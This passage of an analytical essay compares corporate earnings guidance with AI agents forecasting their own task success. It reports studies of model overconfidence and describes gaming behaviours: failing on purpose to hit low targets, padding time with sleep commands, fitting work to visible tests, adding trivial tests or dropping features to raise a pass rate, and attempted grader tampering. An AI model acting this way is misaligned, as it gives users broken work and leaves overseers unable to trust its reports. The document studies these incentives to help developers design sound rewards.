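If each model had always forecast its own overall success rate, its Brier score would have been better (lower) than with any of the forecasts it made before or after the work. For Gemini's forecasts after the work, the score would have been 0.17 instead of 0.65. Forecasts usually fell during the work, but they fell about as much on problems the agent solved as on problems it failed, so a drop gave little warning of failure.

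Asking the copy to look for bugs cut the overestimate by 13 to 15 percentage points. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the forecasts fell equally whether or not the fix worked, so a developer could have done at least as well by lowering every forecast with a formula. With the other two models, the forecasts fell further when the fix had failed, which is more useful, but with only 100 problems that difference could be due to chance.

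In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested how models act on forecasts of their own performance by offering each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model gained $1 if it accepted a contract and succeeded, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and could decline for free. It could complete about half the contracts, so accepting them all would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could complete would earn an average of about 50 cents per contract offered.

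GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose, although it got no better at telling which contracts it could complete. All the models made roughly sensible choices given their own forecasts, but those forecasts were too high.

Overconfidence would also hamper an agent trying to hit a low target by failing on purpose. Suppose it aims to pass exactly 40 of 100 tasks and estimates that it succeeds at 80 percent of those it attempts. It would attempt 50 and deliberately fail the other 50. If its true success rate is 50 percent, it passes only 25. Barkan and colleagues think current models would undershoot their targets by enough for developers to notice.

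These models are now old, but the strongest models of late 2026 are still overconfident. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. The models had practice cases, and a separate grader scored their final work on hidden cases. Each model was then asked to forecast its hidden scores from the logs of its runs. All 14 forecast too high, by an average of 21 points out of 100. Practice scores were 18 points above hidden scores, but the models forecast a difference of only 5.5 points.

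Part of this overestimate may come from the choice of tasks. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which leading agents did well, so tasks that are harder than they look were more likely to stay in. The agents were much better at comparing versions of their own work. On average, the version an agent submitted scored less than two points below its best one.

*Blind Spots* (2026) found that models were overconfident in forecasts they made before starting command-line tasks. The overconfidence ranged from 13 points for GLM-5.2 on the easier of two test sets to 41 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on the harder one. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concluded that agents' stated confidence can help rank tasks, but that developers must recalibrate it before using it as a probability.

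One possible reason is that models forecast what AI systems in general would do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour on tests of traits such as flattery and rule-breaking. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, the average correlation between prediction and behaviour was only 0.24. The correlation was 0.28 when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead.

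Overconfidence affects which of the temptations companies face also apply to an agent. An agent that falls short of its forecast gains nothing by lowering its result, but it has a reason to fool the grader. An agent starts to benefit from failing deliberately when it also forecasts low, and training for accuracy teaches overconfident agents to lower their forecasts.

### Hitting a requested number

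An agent can be good at meeting a target it is given but bad at forecasting. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on 222 tasks for set lengths of time. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of its runs. When no time was set, its forecasts of how long it would take were typically off by a factor of 2.9, and usually too long.

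Astra appears to have met some of its time targets by waiting. In 14 of the 158 runs whose transcripts the researchers classified, it seemed to finish the task and then ran a command to sleep. A user who checked only the clock would have thought the agent had worked as long as asked, much as Marvell's investors saw a company that had met its revenue guidance. But the user had set Astra's target, and the study didn't test whether an agent would also prolong its work to match its own forecast.

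### Whether learning systems change what they predict

An agent could also come to influence its results without planning to, if training rewards that influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this with a simple test. In each round, a learner predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current round's expected squared error. If the other number normally has a variance of 1, that guess lowers the next round's expected squared error by 1.

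Under ordinary training, learners didn't exploit this gain, because the training adjusted them to reduce only the current round's error. The researchers then added a second layer of training, which ran several learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Learners that made the false guess had easier numbers to predict, so they scored better and were copied. In large groups, the false guess often took over, although the researchers hadn't changed how they scored predictions.

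In a second test, a learner played a game against its own previous move. A selfish move gained half a point now and lost a full point in the next round, rather like borrowing from next year's earnings. The researchers rewarded the learner only for the current round, so it should always have made the selfish move. With the second layer of training, many learners avoided the selfish move, which showed that they were responding to future rewards they were meant to ignore.

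Krueger and colleagues mostly fixed both problems by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that when one learner gave up reward, another benefited. This didn't work in a simulated news service, where the second layer of training made predictions of readers' clicks improve faster and readers' interests drift further. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so the result can't show how much real readers' interests would drift.

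Scoring each forecast separately may not reward a model for influencing later events. But if a developer trains many versions of a model and keeps those with the most accurate forecasts, it can favour versions that make their forecasts come true.

A network can also become easier to predict. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained small networks to classify images or film reviews while also predicting the activity of some of their own internal units. Training minimized

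*w*₁ × (classification error) + *w*₂ × (average squared error of the self-prediction).

The same network produces both the activity and the prediction, so training can reduce the second term by improving the prediction or by making the activity simpler. The networks became simpler by two measures, and this effect usually grew as the researchers raised *w*₂. Most networks stayed about as accurate as before, but the smallest ones trained to read handwritten digits failed to do so when *w*₂ was very high.

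A heavy weight on self-prediction therefore damaged the main task, as a heavy accuracy weight can in language models, but for a different reason. The extra task probably interfered with the main one, and nothing in the reward favoured misreading a digit. The researchers compared these networks only with networks that had no second task, so some other extra task might have simplified them too.

Both papers are now mainly of historical interest. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), forecasts that change events now have their own research field, called *performative prediction*, which looks for ways to keep a model accurate after the world has reacted to it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that a firm whose predictions are influential enough can steer people toward outcomes that profit the firm. Research on self-prediction has also advanced, and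 *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) has a network predict both its current activity and what would happen if part of it were altered.

Blandfort and Pawar found that training a language model on records of its own behaviour improved some narrow self-predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training. This side effect made the forecasts less accurate, whereas a manager who adjusts a result is trying to make the forecast look more accurate.

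### Where companies and agents differ

| | Company | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the forecast | Managers, who may decline to give one | The agent, usually because a developer or user asks for one |
| Control over the result | Usually small changes, up or down | Can nearly always fail, but can't always succeed |
| Who measures the result | The company's accountants, with auditors checking | Often a separate grader, sometimes tests the agent wrote |
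| Who repays a borrowed result | The same company, often within a year | Often the user, after the agent has finished |
| How long reputation lasts | Years | Often no longer than one task, unless someone keeps a record |
| Who chooses the reward | The board sets pay, but investors decide how to react | The developer, during training |

The most important difference from companies may be that an agent's reward often ends with the task, so problems that appear later don't reduce it. Such an agent is like a manager in Stein's model who sells every share now, and Stein's formula puts no limit on how much that manager would borrow from next year's earnings. If the agent leaves out error handling to pass today's tests, the user discovers the fault next month and the agent's reward doesn't change. A developer could partly correct this by having the agent maintain the same program over several rounds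 and rewarding its total performance.

An agent's performance can be measured under stricter conditions than a company's. The grader in OWE-Bench ran separately from the agent's workspace and used its own clean copy of the checking code. Agents tried to exploit the scoring in 38 of 2,912 runs, and no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. A company would face something similar only if its auditors kept its books. But many users can't build a grader like this and rely on the agent's own tests.

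A finance chief who misses a forecast has to face the same analysts next quarter, whereas an AI agent often starts a task with no memory of the last one, although its training may reflect earlier results. Giving the agent a record of its past results can help, as it did for Claude Sonnet 3.5 over the nine contracts. But every model that Barkan and colleagues tested remained overconfident after repeated failures.

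A developer can set the accuracy weight at 1 or less, which removes the incentive to fail on a question with one right answer. A company's board can't do the same, because much of the penalty for a miss comes from investors. The developer may lose some of this control once customers use the agent. If customers give higher ratings to agents that hit their estimates, and the developer trains on those ratings, customers are in effect setting the accuracy weight.

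### A coding agent that forecasts its test results

Suppose a user asks an agent for a program with ten features, each with ten tests. The agent forecasts that it will pass 80 percent of the tests. Its reward is the share it passes minus the squared error of its forecast (an accuracy weight of 1). Near the end, seven features work, and the agent is on track to pass 70 percent of the tests.

If the agent controls the tests, it can close the gap without improving the program.

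| What the agent does | Reported pass rate | Working features | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits the program as it is | 70% | 7 | 0.69 |
| Builds the eighth feature | 80% | 8 | 0.80 |
| Adds 50 tests that any program would pass | 80% | 7 | 0.80 |
| Drops two unfinished features and their tests | 87.5% | 7 | 0.87 |

Adding easy tests raises the reward as much as building the eighth feature, and dropping features raises it more. The forecast has little effect on this. Without the penalty for an inaccurate forecast, the four choices would earn 0.70, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.875, so the forecast adds only 0.01 to the gain from adding easy tests. If a separate grader uses its own fixed set of 100 tests, only building the eighth feature raises the reward, of these choices.

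Agents already produce work that does well only on the tests they can see. One OWE-Bench task was to speed up MicroPython, a compact program that runs Python code. GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of MicroPython itself. Across the software tasks, about one attempt in seven passed every practice check but scored zero on the hidden cases. These agents may not have been trying to deceive anyone, and they earned nothing for accurate forecasts.

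The forecast matters more when the agent decides whether to stop. Suppose a grader's fixed tests put it at exactly the 80 percent it forecast, and it could try a rewrite that it can't undo. The rewrite is equally likely to raise the pass rate to 100 percent or lower it to 70. The average result would be 85 percent, five points better than stopping. But the forecast would then be wrong by either 20 points or 10, for an average squared error of 0.025. With an accuracy weight of *k*, the rewrite earns an average of

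0.85 − 0.025*k*,

compared with 0.80 for stopping. If *k* is above 2, the agent does better to stop, although the user would on average get a better program from the rewrite.

Once an agent has exceeded its forecast, each further test it passes still adds to its reward until the surplus reaches 1/(2*k*), which is 50 percentage points when *k* is 1 and 12.5 when *k* is 4. A moderate accuracy weight would therefore rarely lead an agent to hold back an improvement it was sure of, but it could make the agent turn down a promising gamble.

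The agent could also forecast low at the start, as some companies do. Under this reward, forecasting 60 percent and then passing 80 percent earns 0.76, compared with 0.80 for an accurate forecast. A user who likes to see an agent beat its estimate would reward the low forecast instead.

### What carries over

The algebra applies to agents as well as managers, because it depends only on the rewards and on what the forecaster can change. But it only identifies the behaviour that earns the highest reward. An agent may behave differently if it misjudges its chances of success by 20 percentage points, or if it never tried the best option during training.

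Separate experiments support several steps in the comparison. For example, small models have given up on questions, and strong agents have fitted their work to the cases they could see. But none of these experiments had a strong agent commit to a forecast before a long task and then rewarded it for an accurate forecast.

The corporate evidence about motives is only an analogy, because executives worried about their careers and reputations, and a model trained on a numerical reward needn't have anything equivalent. The sizes of the effects don't carry over either. Shore finds that earnings follow the analysts' consensus about one for one, but a developer can't infer from this how far an agent would move its pass rate. The smaller abnormal accruals at companies that guide regularly also don't show that forecasting would make agents more honest.

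The missing experiment, a test of whether forecasts affect results, would be easier to run on agents than on companies. A developer could tell some agents, chosen at random, that they had forecast a 60 percent pass rate and tell the others that they had forecast 80 percent, then give them all the same task. If the agents told 80 percent passed more tests, the forecast would have affected the result. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses interventions to detect when an outcome depends on the prediction made about it.

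Programming would be a good place to start. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that confidence stated partway through a task predicts the outcome better in coding than in online research, perhaps because changes to code persist and make it harder to switch approach. Researchers are also building agents that forecast as they work. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a single model chooses each action and each time gives a probability that the whole task will succeed.

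Some evidence suggests that a stated number can change an agent's work. When Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours instead of four to design an aircraft, it scored 14 points higher, even though most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. That number was a time limit set by someone else, so agents might respond differently to their own forecasts. A developer should therefore run the experiment both with and without a reward for accuracy, to separate the effect of the reward from a tendency to treat any stated number as an instruction.
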